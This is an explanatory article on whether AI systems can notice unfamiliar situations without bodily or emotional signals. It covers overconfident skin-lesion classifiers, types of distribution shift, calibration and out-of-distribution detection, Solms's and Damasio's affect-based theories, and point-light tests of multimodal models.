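# Can AI systems detect unfamiliar situations without bodily or emotional signals?

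## What it means to notice that a situation is unfamiliar

People who encounter something unfamiliar often report unease, surprise or a sense that something is wrong. Engineers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to detect unfamiliar situations without relying on feelings, because a system that carries on as usual in a situation it never learned to handle can do harm with no outward sign of trouble. Researchers disagree about how much of the human mechanism a machine needs. Some neuroscientists hold that feelings, or the bodily regulation behind them, are what let an organism cope with events it could not predict. Other researchers think a number computed inside the machine can serve the same purpose.

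An unfamiliar situation differs from what a system has learned in a way that makes the system's usual responses unreliable. Being new is not enough to make a situation unfamiliar, since every photograph a hospital takes is new and most of them cause no difficulty.

### A classifier with ten answers

Suppose a team trains an image classifier on photographs of ten skin conditions. A patient then comes in with an eleventh condition, and the classifier labels it as one of the ten with 97% confidence.

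The network can be working correctly and still report 97% confidence for a picture that fits none of the ten diagnoses well. For each picture, it computes ten scores, one per diagnosis, and rescales them into ten positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these is the confidence. The rescaling depends only on the differences between the scores, so lowering all ten by the same amount leaves the percentages unchanged. A confidence of 97% therefore means that the picture fits one diagnosis much better than it fits the other nine.

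*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which 64 teams trained algorithms on eight diagnoses, and the organisers tested them on images that included other conditions. The teams knew this in advance and could use a ninth label, "not trained". In a comparison with 18 dermatologists, the algorithms correctly labelled about 6% of the images of other conditions, and the dermatologists about 26%. Guessing evenly among the nine labels would give 11%. The 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, which would lead to many needless biopsies in a clinic.

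The human advantage is hard to interpret. A dermatologist with years of experience treating one of the unlisted conditions only had to notice that it was missing from the list, which is different from sensing that something is strange.

Newer algorithms, and those used for tasks unrelated to skin, can also give wrong answers with high confidence. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* (2026) describes a network that recognises gestures from WiFi signals. The researchers trained it on five gestures and tested it on a sixth, leaving out a different gesture in each of six rounds. Depending on the gesture, the network classified between 49.7% and 74.3% of the unknown samples as one of the five known gestures with a confidence above 80%. Average confidence was 0.76 to 0.83 on the unknown gestures and about 0.91 on the known ones, so lower confidence was a weak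 sign that a gesture was unfamiliar.

### Novelty, surprise, error and uncertainty

In the skin case, novelty is a relation between the picture and the training photographs, so the eleventh diagnosis is novel whether or not anything inside the machine registers it.

Surprise requires a prediction and then an outcome that goes against it. Information theory measures it as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the system had given to the outcome. An outcome rated at 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, and one rated at 1% carries about 6.6 bits. When the classifier returns its diagnosis, there is no surprise because there is no outcome yet to contradict it. Surprise could come a week later, if someone gives the classifier the biopsy report. Even then, the formula gives no finite value for an eleventh diagnosis, because the classifier had assigned it zero probability. A familiar diagnosis can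 also be surprising if the classifier had rated it at 1%.

An error is a wrong answer, and it can occur without novelty. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on three conditions common in emergency departments: hives, shingles and the skin infection cellulitis. It classified 96 of 100 images correctly, and one of its four mistakes had a recorded probability of 1.00. Every patient in the test had one of the three conditions, so none of the mistakes came from a new diagnosis.

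Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data would not remove it. For example, an early melanoma and a harmless mole can look alike in a photograph, and another million photographs would not make them distinguishable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce or eliminate. With enough labelled examples of the eleventh condition, the team could train a classifier with eleven answers. The distinction depends on what is held fixed, such as the available evidence. A biopsy would settle the question about the mole, so that uncertainty is aleatoric only while the photograph is the only evidence.

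A single confidence figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. An even split between melanoma and mole might reflect an ambiguous picture, which calls for a biopsy, or a shortage of training examples, which calls for more training data. Worse, the eleventh diagnosis may produce no visible uncertainty of either kind, as in the earlier example, where the confidence figure was 97%.

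### How the world can shift

Write $x$ for an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ for the correct answer to it. Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while their meaning stays put:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

A postal clerk who moves to a district where people write in an old-fashioned hand encounters letter shapes she has seldom seen, but the addresses mean what they did before. A similar change occurs for the skin classifier when its pictures start to come from a different kind of camera. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) moved a four-diagnosis classifier from images taken mostly through a dermatologist's magnifier to smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms,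 averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 74% to 55%. The patients changed along with the cameras, and real examples seldom involve a change in the images alone.

Concept shift is the reverse. The inputs keep coming as before, and the right answers to them change:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) = P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) give the example of online advertising at the start of a pandemic, when people who had been well served by travel advertisements may suddenly be better served by advertisements for home furnishings. Similarly, dermatologists might change the boundary between two diagnoses, so that the same photograph should now be given the other diagnosis.

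The two shifts leave different evidence. A pure concept shift leaves $P(x)$ unchanged, so the distribution of any score computed from $x$ alone also stays the same. No detector that looks only at inputs can discover such a shift, however good it is. Detection requires feedback about outcomes, such as a missed click, a biopsy result, or a complaint.

The eleventh diagnosis fits neither definition neatly. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Their formula for it is nearly the same as the one for concept shift, but in concept shift the correct answer for an old picture changes to another one on the list, while in semantic shift the correct answer is not on the list at all. The new picture may still look much like the old ones.

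Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they closely resemble familiar ones, as *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) shows. It withheld some diagnoses from training and tested how well six detection methods could pick them out. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best method scored 54% on withheld skin diagnoses and 100% on photographs of everyday objects and scenes, though it had trained on other everyday photographs as examples of unfamiliar images. The 54% is a little suspect because the class list for the skin images includes one diagnosis as both familiar and withheld, but the best scores were also low for withheld eye diseases (60%) and withheld types of bowel tissue (69%).

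### The three jobs of an alarm

An alarm signal is any internal signal that marks a situation as unfamiliar and can interrupt or change what the system is doing. This definition covers three functions, and a system can perform one without the others.

A system must first detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and machine learning has two main tools for this. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how far an input departs from the model's training data. People can also miss unfamiliar things. In the experiment that gave Anthony and colleagues' paper its title, viewers busy counting basketball passes often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

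Good calibration on familiar cases does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones. In the test by Lee and colleagues, stated confidence and accuracy differed by only about two percentage points on average. But the classifier can only return hives, shingles or cellulitis, and the test included only cases of those three conditions, so that figure can't be used to predict how the classifier would perform on a patient with eczema.

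A system could detect that a case is unfamiliar without changing what it does next, for example by writing a score to a log file that nobody reads. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used data covering 26 common skin conditions and 199 rare ones. They proposed that when a condition missing from training is flagged, the model could decline to answer and pass the case to a clinician.

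The usual device is a threshold, and a threshold is only as good as the signal it cuts. A rule that handed over every image below 80% confidence would have sent 6 of the 100 images in the emergency-department test to a person, including two of the four mistakes. The other two, at 0.97 and 1.00, would have gone straight through. For some current systems such a rule would hardly work at all. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three general-purpose models reported almost the same confidence in their first diagnosis on every case, including the cases on which dermatologists were unsure. (Interruption can also happen with no detection behind it. A clinic might send every fiftieth patient to a dermatologist as a matter of routine.)

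The remaining job is to guide what happens next, including what the system learns. After the system stops, the clinic could take a better photograph, order a biopsy, call a specialist or add the case to the next round of training. Knowing only that the case is unfamiliar is not enough to choose among these. A change of camera may call for a new picture, an eleventh diagnosis for a new label, and a concept shift for unlearning an answer that used to be right. Animals can respond to the unfamiliar with fear, which leads them to avoid it, or curiosity, which leads them to explore it. If affect does anything that a plain score cannot, it is likely to be in guiding this choice of response.

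### What "affect-like" can mean

An affective state has some degree of arousal and has valence, meaning that it is good or bad for the system that has it. A feeling is an affective state that the system consciously experiences. A writer who claims that an alarm must be "affect-like" could mean that it must come from a body, that it must have valence for the system, or that the system must consciously feel it.

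In a healthy person, three properties often occur together: a signal comes from the body, it concerns something that can go well or badly for the person, and the person feels it. Man and colleagues connect them in a single account, in which homeostasis keeps the body's internal states within a range compatible with life, and feelings are "the mental expression of these internal viability states". But the properties can also occur separately. Reflexes correct a person's blood pressure all day in response to bodily signals that matter to the person's health, yet the person feels nothing. The sense of where one's hand is also comes from the body, but it is usually neither good nor bad. A program that must earn credit to go on running has something at stake, at least in a thin sense, but has no organs to sense. An ordinary OOD score has none of the three properties.

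So evidence about one property does not transfer to another. If people who sense their own heartbeat poorly turned out to be worse at noticing odd cases, that would support a role for interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, but would leave open whether the signal has to be conscious. If a network with something at stake adapted faster than one without, that would support a role for valence, but it would not be evidence that the network feels anything. A detector that caught every case of an eleventh diagnosis would show that a machine can do the first job without affect, but not that dermatologists do it that way.

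It is easy to confuse feeling a bodily state with keeping track of it. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, observe that models trained on text and images interpret "heat" without ever feeling warmth. They also say that most AI systems lack "internal embodiment", which they define as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. Read literally, that definition describes something an engineer might supply with a battery gauge, a thermometer and some memory, without settling whether the system feels warmth.

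### Three views and where they part

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, holds that uncertainty must be felt, because feeling is how an organism registers that its automatic predictions are no longer enough. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues hold that a machine needs something like a regulated body, with internal states that can go wrong, to adapt as living things do. A third view is that a computed warning signal is enough, provided that it tracks unfamiliarity and affects what the system does next in the right way.

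They part on these points:

- whether people need bodily signals to notice the unfamiliar in the first place, or only to react to it;
- whether a confidence figure that matches accuracy on familiar cases still means anything on unfamiliar ones;
- whether an OOD score can catch a case that looks ordinary, as the eleventh diagnosis may;
- whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, register what they do not know;
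- whether an alarm changes behaviour reliably when nothing is at stake for the system;
- whether conscious feeling adds anything to a signal that already detects, interrupts and guides.

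## The view that uncertainty must be felt

Mark Solms holds that feeling evolved to get organisms through situations that their reflexes cannot handle. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) sets out the argument, expanding on an article he wrote the year before with Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose mathematics he uses. Solms describes consciousness itself as "felt uncertainty". If he is right, a machine that only computes its uncertainty lacks something that people and other animals rely on in unfamiliar situations.

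### Where reflexes run out

The argument starts from homeostasis. A person's core temperature has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and an overheated mammal sweats or pants without deciding to. Solms treats such reflexes as predictions that natural selection has built in, such as the prediction that sweating will cool the body. While the prediction holds, the animal doesn't need to feel anything. Solms does not believe that thermostats are conscious.

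Built-in predictions fail when the surroundings differ from those in which they evolved. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, a summary of his book on consciousness, Solms (2021) gives the example of someone trying to escape from a burning building. Her breathing usually keeps the oxygen and carbon dioxide in her blood in balance without her attention. In a room full of carbon dioxide, breathing no longer does this, and she cannot predict which way to turn because she has never been in a burning building. But she feels that she is suffocating, and the feeling grows or fades as she moves, so if it fades near the stairs, she has a reason to take them.

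Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, tell the same story about a population of animals that have only reflexes. When the reflexes stop working, the animals' behaviour becomes more random. A few happen to do the right thing, survive, and pass on whatever inclined them to do it. The others would have had a better chance if they could have registered how badly they were doing in time to try something else. Solms and colleagues think the function of feeling is to let animals do this.

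The alarm in this example tracks a bodily need, and the unfamiliarity of the building matters only because it leaves that need unmet. The woman would feel the same alarm if someone held her under water in a pool she swims in every day. Carbon monoxide, which has no smell, can poison people without making them feel suffocated. So the example only weakly supports the idea that feeling detects unfamiliar situations. It better supports the idea that feeling guides what an organism does in them, since the woman can use the change in the feeling to choose a direction before she knows anything about the building.

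### Needs that do not add up

A robot with a gas sensor could also search for clean air by moving toward lower readings. Solms would agree, since he says a machine can easily regulate a single need automatically, as a heating system does. He thinks animals require something more because they have many needs, which they cannot add together.

Suppose an animal in a fire is at 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation. If these were amounts of the same thing, Solms and colleagues argue, the animal would have a "total need" of 16/20, which it could reduce by avoiding the flames and ignoring the air. It would then suffocate. Solms's earlier example is an animal at 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness. Going to sleep would lower the total most, but the animal might get eaten. Fear also outranks sleepiness in some situations and not in others.

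Solms concludes that an organism must treat its needs as separate categories, which differ in quality rather than amount, as weight differs from height. This is how he explains why thirst feels different from fear.

The organism must also choose among its needs, since it cannot act on all of them at once. A lecturer with a full bladder may not feel it until the lecture ends and they can do something about it, unless the need becomes too acute to wait. Solms accepts that evolution could in principle produce rules, however unwieldy, that ranked an organism's needs correctly in every predictable situation. In an unpredicted situation the organism has no such rule, and he thinks it then relies on feeling. Within the need that currently has priority, it feels rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant, and it keeps doing whatever makes the uncertainty fall.

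The argument is weakest where it moves from separate needs to felt needs. A spreadsheet keeps weight and height in separate columns, and nobody thinks it feels the difference between them. An engineer who doesn't want a robot to trade air against heat can give it a limit for each and forbid it to cross either. The burning building example shows that a system needs separate variables and some way of ranking them. This is a real constraint on design, but ordinary software can meet it.

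Solms and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that any agent must end up with a single criterion, because it has to pick one course of action. Their own agent uses one number for this, computed from a model in which the needs are still separate.

### Precision and what it can detect

Solms expresses uncertainty mathematically through precision, which is a system's confidence in a signal or prediction. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a thermometer whose errors have a variance of 4 has a precision of 0.25. The brain gives visual signals more precision relative to sounds in daylight than at night.

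In his equations, $e$ is the prediction error, meaning the difference between what the senses register and what the system's model predicted, and $\omega$ is precision. The system tries to keep a quantity called free energy, $F$, as low as possible, and it adjusts its precision accordingly:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e\cdot\omega\cdot e - \log\omega\right), \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\omega^{-1} - e\cdot e\right)$$

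The term $e\cdot\omega\cdot e$ makes an error increase free energy more when the system's confidence, $\omega$, is higher. The term $-\log\omega$ increases free energy as confidence falls. Without it, the system could reduce its free energy to zero by setting its confidence to zero.

If the error is 2 and the precision is 1, free energy is ½(4 − 0) = 2. Precision then changes at a rate of ½(1 − 4) = −1.5. If the error stays at 2, precision falls until it settles at 0.25, where $\omega^{-1}$ equals $e\cdot e$, and free energy is ½(1 + 1.39), or about 1.19. The system cannot lower free energy further by adjusting precision, so it has to reduce the error, either by revising its prediction or by acting. If the woman in the fire reaches better air and the error drops to 1, precision rises back to 1 and free energy settles at 0.5.

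This adjustment detects that errors have become larger than the system's confidence allowed for, but not why. A gauge that alternates between reading 2 too high and 2 too low brings precision to 0.25, and so does a gauge that always reads 2 too high, because the formula squares the error and loses its sign. The alternating errors may be noise, but the system could learn to correct the constant one. The adjustment therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, much as a single confidence figure does.

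The adjustment also requires an error, and the skin classifier has none until a biopsy report arrives. If an unfamiliar case produces exactly the signals the system predicted, $e$ is zero and the formula increases precision.

In Solms's equations for action and perception, an error's influence is proportional to $\omega\cdot e$. In the worked example, that product falls from 2 to 0.5, so a large error that persists loses three quarters of its influence. This makes sense if the error comes from a faulty gauge, but it would be dangerous if the organism were short of air. Solms holds that signals from inside the body take priority, because the organism's biology dictates the beliefs behind hunger or sleepiness and nothing can override them. That could explain why suffocation stays urgent, but it is an additional assumption that the equation for $\omega$ doesn't contain.

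A few lines of code can carry out the adjustment of $\omega$, so the mathematics alone cannot show that anyone feels it. Solms identifies this adjustment with affect. But he also says it is easy to imagine an organism or machine whose precision settings make its responses to error automatic, and that much of the human nervous system works like this.

Critics have suggested other things the adjustment might be. In *Mixed feelings about a hard problem* (NeuroBanter, 2021), a review of Solms's book, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that researchers usually associate precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness. The blog post *Mark Solms’ theory of consciousness* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2021) treats the adjustment as essentially a form of learning.

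Active inference is the framework in which organisms perceive and act to minimise free energy. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), including Friston and Seth, think a theory of consciousness can be developed from it. But in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, they describe the framework as "not a theory of consciousness per se" and note that the same mathematics covers simple reflexes. Since Solms says that reflexes can run without feeling, minimising free energy can't be enough to produce feeling.

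### An artificial agent with three needs

Solms and colleagues are building a simulated agent on these principles. It has three separate needs, which they do not name, and it "survives" only if it meets all of them. In *Engineering Consciousness*, an interview with the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM), Solms describes the agent's world as a grid that passes through four seasons. Where the agent can find what it needs depends on the season, and it can climb a hill to see which season it is.

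The agent has no direct access to its own body. One set of programs simulates the body and the surroundings. At each step, these programs send the agent a limited set of observations, and the agent sends back an action. The agent and the simulation can affect each other only through these observations and actions. Solms and colleagues call the boundary between them a Markov blanket. The agent must therefore infer the state of its needs, and it can be wrong.

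They think this possibility of error gives the agent a point of view. If it could read off the true state of itself and the world, they say, there would be no place for subjectivity. They trace human feeling to the same limitation, since a brain of about 1.5 kg has to infer the state of a 70 kg body through some 10 million sensory neurons. Designers can often let a machine read its battery level or temperature almost exactly. On this account, the more exact those readings are, the less the machine would have to feel about its own body, though it would still be uncertain about its surroundings.

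Solms and colleagues propose looking for signs of feeling with a test that researchers already use on animals. Zebrafish return to the part of a tank where they have received cocaine or morphine, although neither drug meets a nutritional need. Many researchers infer that the fish like how the drug makes them feel. Invited experts voted this test the most convincing in a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness.

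The experimenters would set up a place that gives off the signals that used to accompany a resource but does not contain the resource. The agent would infer that it had a chance to meet the corresponding need, give that need priority, and go there. It would keep coming back until its growing shortage of the resource outweighed the misleading signals. This is a prediction, and Solms and colleagues do not report running the test.

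They also say that passing the test would prove little. They imagine a "zombie" agent, which has no feelings, with a faulty sensor that registers the drug as food. This agent would pass the test and then run out of fuel. Another zombie would notice at once that the place held no food and stop going there. They therefore want researchers to judge the agent by its mechanism rather than its behaviour.

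But the two imagined zombies differ from the real agent in what information they get, which is a separate matter from feeling. The one that stops at once can see the true state of its body, and the one with the faulty sensor never finds out that it is wrong. A program could fall between them, with indirect and sometimes misleading information that it corrects over time, and we wouldn't have to suppose that it felt anything. Satellite navigation works roughly like this when it estimates a car's position from noisy signals and tracks how far off the estimate might be. Solms would reply that the navigation system has no needs of its own, as he and his colleagues say of large language models. That would make needs the important difference, but leave open whether a system with needs must feel them.

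*Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), which Solms co-authored, reports results from an early version of the agent. It compares planning methods on a 10×10 grid where resources shift with the seasons. When the new method simulates a possible course of action, it also works out what the agent would learn along the way and how this would improve its later plans. In early trials, agents using it survived 8.2% longer on average than agents using the method it extends, and 35% longer than agents using a rival approach from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The new method and the one it extends eventually performed equally well, but the new one reached that level 40% faster.

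The agents explore because their planning formula counts what they expect to learn as a benefit. Suppose an agent has found food once at a certain spot and failed to find it once. It estimates the chance of food there at 50%, and one more success would raise that to 67%. At a spot with fifty successes and fifty failures, the estimate is also 50%, but one more success would raise it only to 50.5%. The agent can expect a larger change in belief at the first spot, so it has a reason to go there without a separate signal of unease or curiosity.

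Hodson and colleagues note that the drives behind active inference, to gain reward and reduce uncertainty, "are not unique" to it, and that reinforcement learning tends to reach similar solutions in comparable conditions. Their experiment compared ways of planning and did not test whether feeling helps, but it does show that agents can cope with a small, changing and partly hidden world by computing their uncertainty and acting on it. However, the agents keep their counts over a fixed list of possible states and observations, so an entirely new kind of resource would have no place on the list, just like the eleventh skin diagnosis.

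### Could an unfelt signal do the same work?

Solms cites biological evidence that feeling is very basic in vertebrates. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem reliably causes coma. Children born with little or no cortex, the brain's outer layer, still laugh, cry and show preferences. Electrically stimulating particular brainstem regions has caused sudden, severe depression in people with no psychiatric illness. Solms concludes that the brainstem generates feeling and that all other consciousness depends on it.

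In the NeuroBanter review, Seth agrees that no one should assume these children are unconscious, but he considers it a leap to assume that they are conscious. He adds that activity in cortical networks is the best guide to whether a patient is recovering from coma. Even if Solms is right about the brainstem, this evidence concerns where feeling arises, not whether an animal needs the feeling to behave as it does or whether the underlying brain activity would be enough without it.

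Solms grants that unconscious states could conceivably do everything he assigns to feeling, if evolution had found another way for organisms to register and rank their needs under uncertainty. He replies that in vertebrates it did not. He compares feeling to legs, which humans have even though many species get about without them, and quotes the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot: "Theory is good, but it doesn't prevent things from existing." In the précis, Solms adds that scientists shouldn't set a higher bar for explaining consciousness than for explaining anything else in biology.

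This is a reasonable answer to philosophers who demand that he prove no other mechanism is possible, since biologists can explain walking without showing that legs were inevitable. But in giving it, he also concedes that machines may not need feeling. Vehicles don't need legs to move, and if feeling is like legs in this respect, engineers can look for another way for machines to cope with the unfamiliar. The argument then supports a claim about how vertebrates deal with unpredicted situations, but it gives no reason to think that machines must do it the same way.

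Solms and colleagues also argue for a stronger claim, that a feeling is simply a state that is good or bad from the system's own point of view, differs in quality from its other states, and currently has priority over them. By this definition, a system could not have such states without feeling them. They say the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that an "affective zombie", a being with affect but no experience, is logically impossible.

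One of their arguments contrasts colour with pain. Someone's experiences of red and green could be swapped without anything else having to change, but a person whose pleasure and pain were swapped would soon make fatal choices. So what pain feels like seems closely linked to what it does. But they admit in a footnote that this shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, there are limits on what it can feel like. A state that drives an animal away from fire presumably has to feel bad if it is felt at all, but it might not be felt.

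This view relies heavily on the word "feeling". In the PRISM interview, Solms says that "you cannot feel if you don't feel it", which is true but leaves open whether a state that isn't a feeling could have the same effects. He says he isn't merely playing with words, because the part of the brain that generates affect also generates consciousness. If true, this is a fact about vertebrate brains, so it may not apply to a simulated agent, which has no brainstem.

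Solms and colleagues write that their agent "palpates" its uncertainty, as if probing it with a finger. But a footnote in their paper specifies that this uncertainty is "not itself an observation" but a property of the agent's beliefs, which are probability distributions, and that its main effect is to make the agent look for information. The agent doesn't sense that it is unsure in the way a person in a burning building senses that she is suffocating. New observations change its beliefs, and the spread of those beliefs is used to calculate its next action.

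Feeling uncertain may require something that registers the uncertainty, besides the uncertain belief itself. If so, the present agent does not feel uncertain, yet its designers still expect it to manage in situations they did not program it for. Alternatively, having uncertain beliefs about one's own needs may already be a feeling. That is closer to what Solms thinks, since he regards brain activity and experience as two views of one process, much as lightning and thunder are two signs of one electrical discharge. In that case, an engineer could not add or remove the feeling separately from the beliefs. Copying the agent's design would produce the same behaviour whether or not Solms is right that the agent feels.

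Solms told PRISM that his team was drawing up a list of tests and hoped other researchers would agree to them in advance, so that nobody could change them afterwards. He expected the agent to pass some of the main ones within three to five years. The team is also developing a virtual-reality version of the grid world, in which human volunteers can report their feelings as they search. If the volunteers' unease rose and fell with the uncertainty that the agent computes in the same places, this would be good evidence that human feeling tracks something like precision, but it would not show whether the agent feels uneasy too.

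## The view that a machine needs something like a regulated body

Antonio Damasio, like Solms, traces feeling to homeostasis. But engineers could build the regulated body that he and his colleagues want for machines without first settling whether it would be conscious. The idea grew out of the somatic marker hypothesis, a theory of human decision-making that Damasio developed in the 1990s.

### Markers in the body

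Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Many still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about money, work and friends. He proposed that they had lost a link between situations and bodily reactions.

Suppose a dermatologist sends a patient home with a harmless-looking spot that turns out to be a melanoma. When she hears the news, her heart races and her stomach tightens, and her brain stores a link between that sort of spot and that reaction. The next time she sees a similar spot, her ventromedial prefrontal cortex sets off the reaction again, through brain regions that control the heart and gut. Other regions register the change in her body, which makes her less inclined to send this patient home, even before she has thought it through. Damasio calls the returning reaction a somatic marker. Good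 outcomes also leave markers, which draw people toward an option. A marker can influence a choice without the person noticing.

This is a stronger claim than the observation that people have gut feelings, because it says that the signal travels out to the body and back before it affects the choice. (Damasio's group tested it with a card-gambling task, and researchers still argue over the results.)

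The hypothesis explains more about familiar dangers than about unfamiliar situations. Markers come from experience, so a condition the dermatologist has never seen can only set off the markers of whatever it resembles. If it looks like a harmless mole, her body may stay calm. She might notice that she has no reaction where she would expect one, but something in her brain has to register the missing reaction, and the hypothesis doesn't describe what.

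### Simulating the body

Damasio also allowed for a shortcut, which he called the "as-if body loop". The brain has regions that map the state of the body. In the as-if loop, the prefrontal cortex puts these maps into the pattern that a faster heartbeat would produce. The dermatologist's decision then changes in the same way as before, but her pulse stays steady. Damasio thought that people acquire these shortcuts by first having the real reaction many times.

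This concession removes much of the need for a body, at least at the moment of decision. If a simulated reaction can guide the choice, the system needs stored links between situations and reactions and a way for those links to affect what it does, and a program can have both. The stored reaction probably does not have to represent a racing heart, since an estimate of expected harm could push the choice in the same direction. Programs that learn from rewards already store estimates of this sort.

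Someone who thinks the body matters could answer that the brain had to learn the links from a real body, in which things went well or badly. This objection is about where the values come from, and a machine might get them from another source, such as records of how past patients fared.

A better answer is that a real body can supply information the brain doesn't have. A diner who eats spoiled shellfish for the first time gets sick whether or not her brain predicted it. A simulation would not have warned her, because it can only reproduce reactions her brain has already learned. So the real loop should matter most in new situations, where the as-if loop has the fewest learned reactions to reproduce.

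But this only helps with things that act on the body physically, such as poison, heat and thin air. A photograph of a skin condition can affect a dermatologist's heart only through her brain. If her pulse quickens at a strange picture, some part of her brain has already responded to the picture as strange. The faster pulse might strengthen or prolong that response, but it can't have detected the strangeness. An AI system that reads images or text is in the same position as the dermatologist.

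### Internal and external embodiment

In 2019, Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man applied these ideas to robots. According to a summary by Man and colleagues, the two proposed that a machine with a process resembling homeostasis could have a "feeling-like device" to motivate and evaluate its behaviour, and that this might help it adapt when its data keep changing. They looked to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, partly because a soft body is easier to damage and to fill with sensors.

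Kadambi and colleagues, including Damasio, apply similar ideas to multimodal large language models, which take in images as well as text. Their preprint appeared in October 2025, and the journal *Neuron* published a version in 2026. They distinguish internal embodiment, the ongoing modelling of one's own internal state, from external embodiment, acting in the world by grasping objects, moving around and planning. They think AI research has concentrated almost entirely on the external kind. A robot arm that can open a cabinet has external embodiment even if nothing in it tracks its temperature or charge.

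Proponents of this view see several gaps in current models. Information runs mostly in one direction, from components that turn images into numbers, through the language model, to the answer. The model does not monitor any internal variable from one moment to the next, and its memories are not linked to the state it was in when it formed them. In humans, bodily signals help determine which events people remember and how good or bad the memory seems. Developers also often freeze some components during later training, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to new contexts.

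Kadambi and colleagues do not think adding one more sensor would fill these gaps. A person can walk from a dark cellar into sunlight without harm, but her blood chemistry has to stay within a narrow range. They argue that the brain therefore predicts signals from inside the body with higher precision than signals from outside, and must act to keep the internal signals within range. This resembles Solms's view that bodily signals take priority. Ordinary software could meet this requirement, as with his separate needs, because it concerns how a system treats certain data, not whether the data come from living tissue.

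They also mention small studies in which networks learned to predict their own internal representations while classifying images. The extra task improved the networks' efficiency and performance. This is some evidence that self-modelling is useful, but those networks had no needs and nothing to regulate.

The benchmarks they propose would test internal embodiment more directly. One would place a model in a simulated environment where its energy and temperature fluctuate, and measure whether it rests or looks for food even when this conflicts with its task. Another would link the internal states of several agents and record whether the agents help one another. They offer less for testing self-monitoring. They point out that a model can keep up a persona, or criticise an earlier answer, without estimating its own state, since the earlier answer is in its input. They suggest building on a method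 that lets a model describe its own internal representations in words.

None of these benchmarks puts a system in a situation that differs from what it has learned. An agent could become very good at eating when its energy runs low and still fail to notice that the food had changed. A homeostatic test could include such a change, for example by using a sign that once marked food to mark something harmful.

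### Dots that looked like a constellation

The main example of the gap between humans and machines comes from point-light displays, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. These displays show only about a dozen dots, placed on the main joints of a human body, and people see a person in them at once. When Kadambi and colleagues showed such an image to Google's Gemini 2.0, it answered that the picture appeared to be a constellation. Later versions recognised the body, but turning the image by 20 degrees disrupted the answers of every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

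Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test based on the same idea in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*. They used motion-capture recordings of 158 single-person actions, such as sweeping a floor, and 70 interactions between people. Six models had to pick the right description of each recording out of three. Two human raters got about 93% right, and guessing would give 33%. The models averaged 37.6% on single-person actions and 35.1% on interactions.

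The paper reports that every model did better than chance, but several of its scores are below the 33% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, picked the right label for 25.7% of the interactions. With only 70 clips, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 22% and 44%, so most of the interaction scores are consistent with guessing. The best result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 48.5%, for naming the intention behind an interaction.

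The models also received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels, which show just a moment of the movement. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information. Developers have since released stronger models, and according to the preprint on embodiment, better training and design will probably overcome such failures.

That is still a poor result, and Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* They asked 53 models to generate point-light animations, and more than 90% of the models failed to produce even a basic human figure.

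But a model can fail to recognise something and still detect that it is unfamiliar. A model that mistook the dots for stars might have had low confidence in that answer, or as much confidence as it would have about a photograph of a cat, and we can't tell which from one wrong answer. To find out, researchers would need to measure the model's confidence on ordinary and rotated displays, let it say that it doesn't know, and check whether it used that option more often when it was wrong.

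The larger test did none of this. The models had to choose one of three descriptions and could not decline. If a model gave an "uninformative" response, the researchers treated it as a failed attempt, took frames from a slightly different part of the clip and tried again, up to three times. Some of those responses may have been exactly the evidence needed to study unfamiliarity, such as a statement that the dots were too sparse to interpret.

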